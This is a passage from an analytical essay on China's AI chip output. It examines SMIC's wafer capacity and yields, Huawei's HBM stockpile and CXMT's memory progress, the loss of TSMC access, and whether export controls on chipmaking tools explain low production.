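The estimates are also hard to reconcile. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mostly for Ascend chips. With 80 dies on a wafer and a 30% yield, a full year at that rate would produce 2 million working dies. J.P. Morgan forecast only 600,000 to 650,000 Huawei dies from Chinese fabs that year. Both forecasts could be right only if the average yield were about 9% or if SMIC didn't reach 7,000 wafers a month until late in the year.

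Nobody has published a measured yield for the Ascend 950, and the best indirect evidence comes from TechInsights. After taking apart the Kirin 9030, the firm argued in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips, because yields would be too low on dies so much larger than a phone processor. Its *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) suggested that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. By then the 950PR, which has two mid-sized dies, was already in volume production. The March assessment was probably too pessimistic about dies of 400 square millimetres, though it may well be right about dies twice that size.

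### Two readings of the Ascend 950

McGuire took the 950's weaker published performance as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and had made few or none of the earlier chips. The size of the 950's dies was not yet known. Epoch AI sees its smaller dies as a way to improve yield. In his ChinaTalk interview, McGuire had also said that Huawei might be moving from two dies to one slightly better die, but the 950 has two smaller dies, which rules that out.

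The wafer calculation supports Epoch AI. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the smaller dies nearly double the computing power from each wafer. The 950 may have more defects than the 910C because N+3 is newer than N+2, the process SMIC uses for its 910C dies, and TrendForce considers N+3 less stable. But a wafer of 950s would provide less computing power than a wafer of 910Cs only if N+3 had more than 0.37 defects per square centimetre, almost twice the rate in the example.

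It also supports part of what McGuire says, because the advantage of smaller dies depends on a high defect rate. With 0.05 defects per square centimetre, 72% of the larger dies would work, and switching to smaller ones would raise computing power per wafer by about 30% instead of 95%. Huawei would also have to assemble and connect about 55% more chips for the same computing power. A company with TSMC's yields would have much less reason to switch. Nvidia, which has TSMC's yields, puts two dies of nearly the maximum size into each Blackwell chip.

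SMIC probably does have the yield problem that McGuire suspected, and the 950 is a sensible response to it. The chip's weaker performance should, if anything, let SMIC make many more of them, so it is not evidence of low output. It also does not establish that SMIC made no 910C dies, because SMIC could have made some at a yield that Huawei considered too low to continue with.

The design may also be a sign that Huawei expected working dies to be scarcer than memory. It reduced the logic in each package by 40%, which saves silicon. If it had plenty of working dies and too little memory, it would want as much logic as possible beside each stack of memory. This is only a hint, because Huawei also redesigned the memory and must have settled much of the design well before production.

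The yield problem will return when Huawei starts stacking logic dies, which it plans to do with Ascend chips in 2030. In Epoch AI's example, about half of all two-die stacks of Kirin processors would work, since both dies have to be good. For dies of 800 square millimetres, the share would be about 1%. Testing the dies before joining them would help a lot, but some bonding methods join whole wafers, so the bad dies can't be left out.

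### What 90 immersion machines can print

The number of wafers depends first on the lithography machines. The American Enterprise Institute's estimate of several million wafers from the 90 machines bought in 2024 starts from a speed of at least 275 wafers an hour for each machine:

275 × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ 2.4 million passes a year

90 machines × 2.4 million ≈ 216 million passes a year

A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen of the layers are so fine that an immersion machine has to expose them two, three or four times. If all twelve need four exposures, the total rises from 80 to 116:

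216 million ÷ 116 ≈ 1.9 million wafers a year

That is about 155,000 wafers a month. To reach even 3 million a year, the immersion machines could make no more than 72 passes on each wafer, so older dry machines would have to print many of the simpler layers. That is plausible, since dry machines are cheaper. A more serious objection is that no machine runs at full speed all year. At half the theoretical rate, the 90 immersion machines could still process about 78,000 wafers a month while printing every layer.

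On the same cautious assumptions, a fab would need about 70 immersion machines to make 60,000 wafers a month. China bought more than that in a single year and already had others. Even if memory makers and fabs for older chips took many of them, a shortage of these machines probably doesn't explain low output in 2026.

A fab can process only as many wafers as its scarcest type of machine allows. Splitting patterns in four adds the most work for deposition and etching machines, and it also gives inspection machines more steps to check. American companies are strong in all three types, and the 2022 rules barred them from supplying advanced Chinese fabs. 3DTested reports that SMIC developed N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. If its production lines rely on the same equipment, a shortage of these machines could keep SMIC from processing more wafers even if it has plenty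 of lithography machines.

### The wafers that a million Ascends need

SemiAnalysis believes SMIC has more than enough wafers, and estimates 45,000 a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 a month in 2026.

The yield example shows that Huawei would need few of those wafers. Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. At that rate, a wafer yields about 8 finished 910Cs or 24 finished 950s.

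| For a million chips a year | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 125,000 | 41,000 |
| Wafers a month | 10,400 | 3,450 |
| Share of 45,000 wafers a month | 23% | 8% |
| Share of 60,000 wafers a month | 17% | 6% |

SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion. It wrote that SMIC could make more than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity, and a million 910C dies would indeed take about 9% of 45,000 wafers a month. It also wrote that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of dies a month. It must have meant millions a year, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of that size even if every one works. At a 26% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would provide about 5 million working dies a year.

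If these capacity figures are right, SMIC could make several times as many Ascend dies as Huawei needs in 2026. Something other than tools would then limit the number of finished chips, and SemiAnalysis thinks it is memory.

### Signs of a wafer shortage in 2026

Most reports from 2026 describe a shortage. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than design. TrendForce had already warned that a "capacity crunch" at SMIC could hold back Cambricon, whose chips compete with Huawei's and with phone processors for wafers.

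SMIC's own statements are less specific. On 13 November, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said that supply for AI-related chips would stay tight through 2027 because of demand from data centres and private clouds (Che and Baptista 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). But many of the chips SMIC counts as AI-related do not need a 7 nm line. SMIC was raising wafer prices by August, when James reported that it had told customers to expect "fairer pricing". Those increases could also reflect older chips, since Zhang (2026), in *China’s SMIC, Hua Hong Post Triple-Digit Profit Gains for Second Quarter*, attributed SMIC's results partly to tight supply on older processes.

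Zhao also said that some of SMIC's equipment orders now take more than 24 months to arrive, which affects its capital spending this year. This is SMIC's most direct statement that a lack of machines is slowing its expansion. He did not say which machines were delayed or whether export licences contributed. Toolmakers everywhere are busy with the AI boom, so SMIC might be waiting even without the controls.

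A new American rule that took effect on 19 November may soon worsen competition for wafers. Previously, a mainland Chinese company could have a chip with up to 30 billion transistors made abroad if the foundry or packaging company certified the count. The rule ended this for chips at 16 nm and below. 凤凰网 reported on 28 November that designers without an American ruling that their chip is exempt must now wait for a licence or find a production line in mainland China. It also cited market rumours that TSMC had suspended affected orders.

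The rule could weaken one of SemiAnalysis's reasons for optimism. In 2025 the firm argued that SMIC could give more wafers to AI chips because TSMC made Xiaomi's and Oppo's phone processors. If such orders move to SMIC, they will compete with Ascend dies for wafers.

### Explaining a shortage with capacity to spare

Phone processors explain part of the discrepancy. If Huawei's roughly 50 million phone chips a year were all the size of the Kirin 9020, and 70% of the chips on each wafer worked, a wafer would provide about 320 working chips and Huawei would need 13,000 wafers a month. Cheaper phones probably use smaller processors, so this estimate may be too high. Still, phone chips could easily take more of SMIC's wafers than AI chips do. They also make better business sense for SMIC while large dies yield so poorly, which SemiAnalysis gives as the reason Ascend dies get a small share of SMIC's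 capacity.

The rough budget for 2026 below uses Epoch AI's forecast for the Ascend 950 and the middle of the forecast range for Cambricon. It assumes that each Cambricon chip has one die as large as a 910C's, and that a quarter of the AI chips fail in packaging.

| Product | Chips a year | Yield | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processors | 50 million | 70% | 13,000 |
| Ascend 950 | 1.07 million | 45% | 3,700 |
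| Cambricon | 400,000 | 20% | 2,800 |
| Total | | | 19,500 |

Making the dies for this year's 430,000 Ascend 910Cs at SMIC, instead of using up Huawei's TSMC stock, would add 4,500 wafers a month. Smaller designers would need some wafers too, but it would still be hard to fill 45,000 a month, let alone 60,000.

Low yield alone can't explain the gap. Production takes eight months, so most of the chips finished in 2026 come from wafers started when SemiAnalysis put capacity at about 45,000 wafers a month or less. If the phone processors and Cambricon's chips used the wafers shown in the table and the Ascend 950 used the rest of the 45,000, the Ascend 950's yield would have to be about 6%. Published yields for SMIC's large dies are several times higher, and it would be strange for Huawei to base its 2026 plans on a process with such a low yield.

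SMIC's usable capacity is therefore probably well below SemiAnalysis's estimate. Other sources also suggest lower figures. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to raise its 7 and 5 nm output fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies it started from about 20,000. The same article puts combined capacity at 22 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. If that is right, 45,000 at 7 nm and below would leave little or nothing for 14 nm chips. Goldman Sachs's forecast implies a supply of only about 9,300 wafers a month in 2025, but it may count only usable output. If SMIC's capacity were 20,000 wafers a month, it would be almost exactly full in 2026.

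SemiAnalysis may also have counted machines that SMIC has installed but cannot yet run at full speed. Its figure would then be a forecast of the lines' later capacity, and the shortage would ease as SMIC brought those machines up to full speed.

If SMIC serves Huawei first, Cambricon and the smaller designers can be short of wafers while Huawei has enough and is waiting for memory instead. In 2025 Huawei still had its TSMC dies, so it needed few wafers from SMIC. In 2026 it needs many more, just as other designers are increasing their orders. SemiAnalysis may have been right that wafers were not the bottleneck when it wrote, but too confident that they would not become one.

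The Chinese government appears to think SMIC's production lines are not enough. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. The government would have little reason to make its leading foundry share its best technology with a competitor if two-thirds of the foundry's advanced capacity were unused. TrendForce reports that officials are also pressing other chipmakers to expand, and that several fabs linked to Huawei are preparing to make advanced chips.

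### More wafers or better ones

SMIC can increase output without buying more machines by reducing defects. Halving the defect density from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimetre would raise the yield of an Ascend 950 die from 45% to 67%, giving about 50% more working chips per wafer. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC has its best engineers working on yield. They have to work with long production times and without the newest American inspection machines, but yields usually improve as a fab gains experience, which export controls cannot take away.

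SMIC's target of 100,000 wafers a month would take about 116 immersion machines on the cautious assumptions above. China could meet that need from its existing fleet if it gave enough of those machines to advanced logic. Tom's Hardware also reports a goal of half a million wafers a month by 2030, which would take about 580 machines, more than China is likely to own today. China's own manufacturer plans to build only about 20 in 2027. If China pursues the larger goal, access to ASML's immersion machines could begin to limit how many wafers it can make.

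Hua Hong's plants currently offer one of the quickest routes to more 7 nm wafers, because they can start from a process that SMIC has already developed. In April 2026, Washington ordered American toolmakers to halt certain shipments to these plants. That order could reduce the number of AI chips by keeping a second Chinese foundry from equipping its lines, even if SMIC has all the lithography machines it can use.

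## Memory, lost access to TSMC and other limits on output

Output could have stayed low even if SMIC had owned every chipmaking tool it wanted. Huawei has also been short of memory, lost access to TSMC and had to win customers away from Nvidia. Memory is probably the most important of these limits, and the hardest to separate from the effects of the tool controls.

### The HBM stockpile

Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, according to *Escape Velocity* (2026), an essay from the technology consultancy Futurum. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes, for a total of 128. The older 910B has half as much.

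Huawei had to buy this memory abroad, and it had time to prepare. The United States announced the memory controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. In that month alone, SemiAnalysis found, Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China. Samsung had failed to win orders from Western makers of AI chips, and officials and journalists had been signalling the restrictions for months. Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, and other sellers and routes brought China's total to 13 million:

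13,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 per chip ≈ 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs

That is twice as many chips as Huawei made in 2025. It is an upper limit, because some packages fail and other Chinese designers took some of the memory.

The controls probably covered HBM2E, an older generation of memory, although SemiAnalysis writes that they covered only more advanced memory. Epoch AI says the Samsung memory in the stockpile was largely HBM2E, and Samsung would have had little reason to rush to ship it if it could have kept selling it.

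Some HBM still reached China after the deadline. SemiAnalysis alleged that two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, had supplied China with non-functional chips carrying HBM, which a buyer could presumably remove and reuse. By September 2025 it believed this trade had stopped because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal, but it did not rule out other routes. In October 2026, Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more.

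Smuggling memory can add to Huawei's output but is unlikely to transform it. Epoch AI considered a scenario for 2028 in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provide. The memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price of $15 a gigabyte, and Huawei would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

### CXMT's progress

The memory controls would matter much less if CXMT could replace the foreign HBM, but its progress has been slower than Chinese chip designers needed. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had postponed HBM3, the generation after HBM2E, to the second half of 2026. In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head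 were testing it and could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters the first yield figures on 28 October. Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, and it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT still planned to begin limited production within two months, because Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough memory to raise output. Samsung was already selling HBM4, so CXMT was at least one generation behind.

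Stacking can make a modest difference in quality look very large. To make HBM, a manufacturer thins memory dies, etches holes through them, fills the holes with metal and piles the dies up, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers has a 96% chance of succeeding, the yield is:

0.96⁸ ≈ 72%

With an 84% chance for each layer, it is:

0.84⁸ ≈ 25%

These chances are illustrative because neither company publishes its losses by layer. But they suggest that CXMT could be closer to a usable process than its yield implies, and that its output could rise quickly if it fixed a few recurring faults.

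### A late start or refused tools

When the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei launched CXMT in 2016, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had accumulated four decades of patents, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). CXMT had no memory technology of its own, so it built on the designs of Qimonda, a German company that had gone bankrupt in 2009. It licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents only in December 2019.

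CXMT started on HBM even later. It began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, according to Reuters' sources. SK Hynix was already shipping HBM3E in volume that year, according to Futurum. CXMT's first limited production should come about two years later, which is unsurprising given its late start. CXMT also had less reason to hurry until the end of 2024, because Chinese designers could legally buy Samsung's memory.

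CXMT has nearly caught up in ordinary memory despite the tool controls. It earned 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier. *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that a flagship phone with CXMT's LPDDR6, the newest type of phone memory, was among the first on the market. A company that can make LPDDR6 has most of the machines it needs to make the dies inside an HBM stack, though not necessarily the best ones.

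Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month, or 2%, for HBM. This was partly because ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM. A worldwide memory shortage pushed CXMT's operating margin to about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to help raise HBM production to about 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027.

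CXMT also lacked some of the extra machines that turn an ordinary memory line into an HBM line, but SemiAnalysis did not think the existing controls would stop it from getting them for long. CXMT had a stockpile of tools and could still buy leading equipment from Japanese suppliers for making the holes through the dies. The controls restrict some machines for bonding the layers, including those made by the South Korean firm Hanmi, but SemiAnalysis thought CXMT could run older ones more slowly at little extra cost.

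Still, the controls on tools probably do CXMT some harm. Reuters reports that lacking the most advanced equipment makes it harder for CXMT to close the gap. According to Epoch AI, the controls cover Lam's machines for etching the holes, but not Tokyo Electron's, and also cover the deposition machines that fill the holes. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT spends over 30% more per bit than its three main rivals to make DDR5, the current standard for computer memory. Either inferior machines or inexperience could explain both this higher cost and the low HBM yield.

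The late start and the small share of wafers probably explain most of the shortage of Chinese HBM up to 2026. The tools CXMT has been denied are likely to matter more as it attempts newer generations. If its HBM3E yield were still near 25% after two years of volume production, inexperience would no longer be a convincing explanation.

### The forecast of 300,000 Ascends

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei to little more than 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. It expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for that many chips. The forecast was far too low. Huawei passed that number within the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million for the whole year.

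Epoch AI's breakdown by memory source shows where the other chips came from:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | SemiAnalysis's assumption in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | Unsuitable for leading models |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | The 2024 stockpile, which smuggling in 2025 made last longer | Gone by the end of 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | Included |
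| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | None |

SemiAnalysis was roughly right about Chinese HBM. Its figure of 250,000 to 300,000 chips is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, although the 950DTs in Epoch AI's model carry 96 gigabytes each, less than a 910C. The difference between the two totals comes almost entirely from memory other than Chinese HBM.

The largest part of it, 750,000 chips, comes from Huawei's decision to put slower memory in the 950PR, the chip meant mainly for processing prompts. CXMT could supply that memory in volume because it resembles the ordinary kind that CXMT already makes well. SemiAnalysis had considered that Huawei might use slower memory, but dismissed the possibility because such chips would be poor at running leading models on a large scale.

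The stockpile also lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks and that 80% of packages work. It then subtracts the memory in the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that it thinks drew on the stockpile in late 2024 and 2025:

Huawei's share: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166.4 million GB

Used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 121.6 million GB

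Left for 2026: 166.4 − 121.6 = 44.8 million GB

910Cs from the remainder: 44.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB = 280,000

Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because it thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM for some of its 2025 production, which saved enough stockpiled HBM to make that many chips.

The result depends heavily on how many chips Huawei had already made. If all the Ascends that SemiAnalysis counted in 2024 and 2025 used the stockpile, and those from 2024 were all 910Bs, what was left would have been enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. The smuggling estimate is weaker still. Epoch AI treats unusually high revenue at CoAsia and Faraday as sales of smuggled HBM and converts it to an amount of memory at $15 a gigabyte. If Chinese buyers paid several times the normal price, the same revenue would represent much less memory.

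### How hard a limit memory is

Huawei got around the HBM shortage in 2026 by making half of its 1.5 million chips without HBM. Those chips are less useful, since the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Of the 750,000 chips with HBM, 510,000 depend on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory in 2026, so the number of Ascends with HBM in 2027 will depend much more on CXMT and smugglers.

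The evidence that memory was the main limit on Huawei's output in 2025 is weaker than SemiAnalysis suggested. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have finished 1.175 million chips that year with enough HBM, instead of 805,000. But if Epoch AI is right, Huawei ended the year with enough memory for another 430,000 910Cs. In that case, either Huawei was saving memory for 2026 or something else, such as packaging or a shortage of working dies, also limited output.

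SemiAnalysis also estimated that without the memory shortage, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That almost certainly overstates the effect of the shortage. At a yield of 26%, with a quarter of packages failing, making 5 million 910Cs would take about 52,000 wafers a month. Huawei would need most of the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC has, and SMIC's usable capacity is probably well below that estimate.

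China's requests in trade talks suggest that memory was at least its most urgent problem in 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. But they may have chosen the request they thought Washington was most likely to grant.

By late 2026 Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50%, and Reuters reported that rising memory costs had made it harder for them to expand production. Memory is scarce everywhere, so the controls don't explain all of this. Epoch AI notes that even Nvidia is reducing the memory in a future chip because of cost and limited supply.

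### The 2020 rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC

Huawei lost access to TSMC before memory became a problem. In late 2018, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors, and TSMC made the processors for both, according to CSIS. TSMC also made Huawei's AI chips. Huawei could match the world's best chip designers and did not need a Chinese foundry for its most advanced products.

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but this had little effect on TSMC's work for the company. The listing restricted goods subject to American rules, which usually did not cover chips made in Taiwan to a Chinese design. Huawei even began to replace American chips with its own designs, which TSMC and other foreign foundries manufactured.

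In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule so that foreign factories needed a licence to make chips that Huawei had designed if they used American technology. This covered every advanced foundry, since all of them used American machines. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, and it stockpiled them until August, when the department extended the rule to any chip made with American technology for sale to Huawei.

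Huawei's worldwide revenue fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. Early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019. The disruption to its AI chip production was even greater, if McGuire is right that Huawei made none until 2024.

The rule reduced Huawei's supply of chips, but it probably increased the number made in China. Huawei had to give SMIC designs that it would otherwise have sent to Taiwan, and SMIC gained a large customer with excellent engineers. By March 2023, CSIS reports, the Chinese government had put the two companies at the centre of a new drive for self-reliance. If TSMC had remained available, Huawei would have had less reason to accept SMIC's lower yields, and when it secretly regained access to TSMC, it ordered millions of dies. Losing TSMC therefore explains why Huawei had few AI chips from 2020 to 2024, but not why Chinese fabs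 made so few.

The foundry controls bind TSMC only because it uses American chipmaking machines. They did so much damage because SMIC could not take over TSMC's work. But CSIS attributes SMIC's difficulty with complex 7 nm chips in 2021 mainly to inexperience with machines it already had, and not necessarily to a lack of equipment. If so, the controls on chipmaking tools were not the main reason SMIC was not ready then.

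In 2020 Washington also stopped American firms from renewing Huawei's licences for chip-design software. Huawei announced its own software for 14 nm chips only in March 2023, and industry officials told CSIS that it had most likely designed its 7 nm phone chip of that year with a pirated American program. The restriction seems to have inconvenienced Huawei without seriously limiting output.

### Packaging

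Even with good dies and enough HBM, Huawei loses some chips when its suppliers join the parts during packaging. TrendForce wrote in June 2026 that China's access to CoWoS, TSMC's method of placing logic and HBM side by side, remained "severely constrained". Analysts cited in the state newspaper Global Times also named advanced packaging as a limit on output and delivery speed (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*).

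Packaging losses probably have a moderate effect on output. If 75% of chips survive packaging, as industry sources told CSIS, perfect packaging would raise output by a third. It would also save memory, because at a 75% yield Huawei has to start four 910Cs, with 32 HBM stacks, to finish three that contain 24.

Packaging is one of China's stronger fields. Foreign companies have sent chips there for assembly for decades, which has given firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian experience and scale. Export controls also don't cover most machines for bonding dies together. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch leader in one type of advanced bonder, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Those machines are used more for newer stacking methods than for today's Ascend chips, but the sales are a sign that tool controls have not kept Chinese packaging firms from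 getting important equipment.

### Software and the preference for Nvidia

Immature software makes Huawei's Ascend chips less useful, which could reduce output by reducing orders. Huawei released CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software, in 2018, and developers still find it much harder to use. Software can make a large difference to a chip's performance. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per processor with one program and 9,228 with another.

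Huawei has tried to solve part of this problem in hardware. The Ascend 950 can run CUDA-style programs, but the circuitry for this takes up some of the area on each die. Better software would make each chip more valuable and might eventually free a little of that area, but it would not increase SMIC's wafer output or Huawei's memory supply.

For years, buyers who could choose usually chose Nvidia. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million AI chips in China in the first half of 2025, roughly four times as many as Huawei. Its shipments fell to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, which was still 34% of the market, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Bernstein had expected a share of only 8% for the year. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026)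 attributes the decline to American restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips and the need for Chinese companies to get approval for imports.

The preference persists, at least for training leading models. Nvidia still dominated such training in July, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

Weak demand can lower output only if suppliers have unsold chips or spare capacity. That may have been true for some Chinese designers before October 2022, when Nvidia's best chips were still legal. It is not true in 2026, when Huawei has more orders than it can fill. Cambricon's third-quarter sales fell short of expectations because chips were scarce, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). The earlier preference for Nvidia may still have had a lasting effect, because SMIC received few orders for large AI dies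 and so had less opportunity to learn how to make them.

Tool controls caused neither of these problems. The chip controls removed Nvidia's best processors from the market, which gave Chinese developers a reason to improve the software for Ascend.

### State money and management

Waste and corruption could also have reduced the output China got for its spending. In 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities investigated several executives connected with the Big Fund. The cases suggest that some of the money was at risk of misuse, but they are hard to link to any particular shortage of AI chips.

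CXMT is a good counterexample. State investors from Hefei paid 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase of the project in 2016, and they kept supporting it for nearly a decade. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025 but still had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan. A private fund that had to return its investors' money by a fixed date would have found it difficult to provide such long support. Hefei also brought packaging firms and a gas supplier close to the factory.

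China needed HBM, but until the end of 2025 CXMT used nearly all its wafers for ordinary memory. This was sensible for CXMT but hurt Chinese AI chip designers. The allocation resulted from management decisions in China, however much foreign controls made HBM harder to produce.

### The gap in 2018

SMIC was already about two generations behind the leaders when the campaign began, and CXMT was only two years old. This gap would have kept Chinese output of AI chips low for several years under almost any policy. SMIC had to learn to run a 7 nm process before it could make large dies, and CXMT had to master ordinary memory chips before it could stack them. The tool controls could only have made the gap last longer, so they should have mattered more relative to the original gap as time passed, especially after October 2022.

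The dates in the table are rough, because several of the factors overlapped.

| Factor | Years in which it mattered most | Link to the tool controls |
|---|---|---|
| Starting gap in manufacturing and memory | 2018–2023 | The controls did not cause it but may have prolonged it |
| Buyers' preference for Nvidia | 2018–2022, and less strongly until 2025 | None; the chip controls weakened it |
| Lost access to TSMC | 2020–2024, for Huawei's supply | Indirect: it hurt because SMIC was not ready, mainly for lack of experience at first; it probably raised production in China |
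| Immature software | Until 2025, while buyers had more choice | None |
| Shortage of HBM | 2025–2026, and probably 2027 | Partial: the memory controls cut off imports, while CXMT lagged mainly because of its late start and partly because of refused tools |
| Packaging losses | 2025–2026 | Weak: most bonding machines are still available |
| Management and corruption | No clear period | None |

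## What China would have made with the tools

Miller's claim is about cause, so testing it requires comparing the number of AI chips China makes with the number it would have made if it could have bought the machines. The second number has to be estimated by imagining a world in which the sales went ahead, and the estimate depends on what else differs in that world. Huawei orders its AI chips from SMIC because it is barred from using TSMC, and Chinese companies buy from Huawei partly because they cannot easily get Nvidia's best processors. If those restrictions disappeared along with the tool controls, SMIC would have better machines but might lose Huawei, its best customer.

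### Three cases

| Case | Machines SMIC can buy | Who makes Huawei's dies | Likely effect on the number of AI chips made in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools allowed; foundry, memory and chip controls kept | All, including EUV | SMIC | Higher than today, until memory runs short |
| No controls at all | All, including EUV | Probably TSMC | Uncertain, possibly lower than today |
| EUV and immersion DUV both refused | Only older dry lithography machines | SMIC, on the immersion machines it already had | Lower than today, perhaps close to zero |

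The first case is the proper test of Miller's claim because it changes only the tool controls. It assumes that SMIC would have worked for Huawei, as it has in reality, despite the 2020 foundry rule, which covers SMIC as well as TSMC.

Miller does not choose between the first two cases. In AI Frontiers he asks how much progress China would have made "in the absence of export controls", which describes the second. But he then imagines SMIC making Huawei's Ascend chips for Chinese technology companies, which fits the first much better.

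### Miller's scenario

In Miller's scenario, SMIC receives its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably buys many more. The Chinese government invests more to help SMIC enter advanced chipmaking. SMIC becomes a far larger producer of advanced AI chips than Samsung, Intel or any other company except TSMC. Western chipmakers expect SMIC to push down their profits, so they invest less. Better tools also help CXMT make HBM, and SMIC may produce enough Ascend chips to supply the Chinese companies that now try to buy Nvidia's.

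China could have afforded twenty EUV machines. At $150 million each, they would have cost $3 billion, or 8% of what Chinese customers paid the five leading toolmakers in 2024. The Dutch government would also have found it harder to explain refusing a second machine after allowing the first.

The prediction of second place is weaker than it sounds, because Samsung and Intel make so few leading AI chips that a company could rank second and still be far behind TSMC. Chinese fabs will probably make the dies for about 1.4 to 1.6 million Huawei and Cambricon chips in 2026, so SMIC may already be second by number of data-centre chips. Miller also makes the much bolder prediction that SMIC would have been a "close second" in advanced chip manufacturing generally.

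### Samsung and Intel had EUV

Samsung and Intel could buy EUV machines throughout this period, but neither became a large maker of leading AI chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's main data-centre processors and also made Intel's own AI accelerator, Gaudi 3. Besides EUV machines, a chipmaker needs good yields on very large dies, advanced packaging and customers willing to risk an important product on its process.

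Liang Mong-song, who became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017, had earlier helped Samsung jump from 28 nm to 14 nm and win orders from Apple. He brought about 200 engineers with him, according to Zafar in *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. With EUV, Liang might have repeated at SMIC what he did at Samsung, but Samsung's record suggests this would not have been enough to rival TSMC in AI chips.

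The comparison is less damaging to Miller's argument if the foundry controls stay in place. Samsung and Intel had to persuade designers to leave TSMC, but Huawei could not legally stay. SMIC would have had a large, technically excellent customer that had to put up with its early problems.

### SMIC's progress without EUV

SMIC was catching up quickly before the lack of EUV began to matter. In December 2020 Liang tried to resign after the board gave a senior post to his former boss at TSMC. In his letter to the board, which Zafar reproduces in translation, he wrote that more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years. The company planned trial production at 7 nm for April 2021.

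Liang also wrote in the letter that SMIC was working on the eight hardest technologies for 5 nm and 3 nm, but that full development could begin only when the EUV machine arrived. He was defending his record and may have exaggerated SMIC's progress. Still, the letter is the best public evidence from inside the company that the missing machine was holding up its next processes, and it fits Miller's account.

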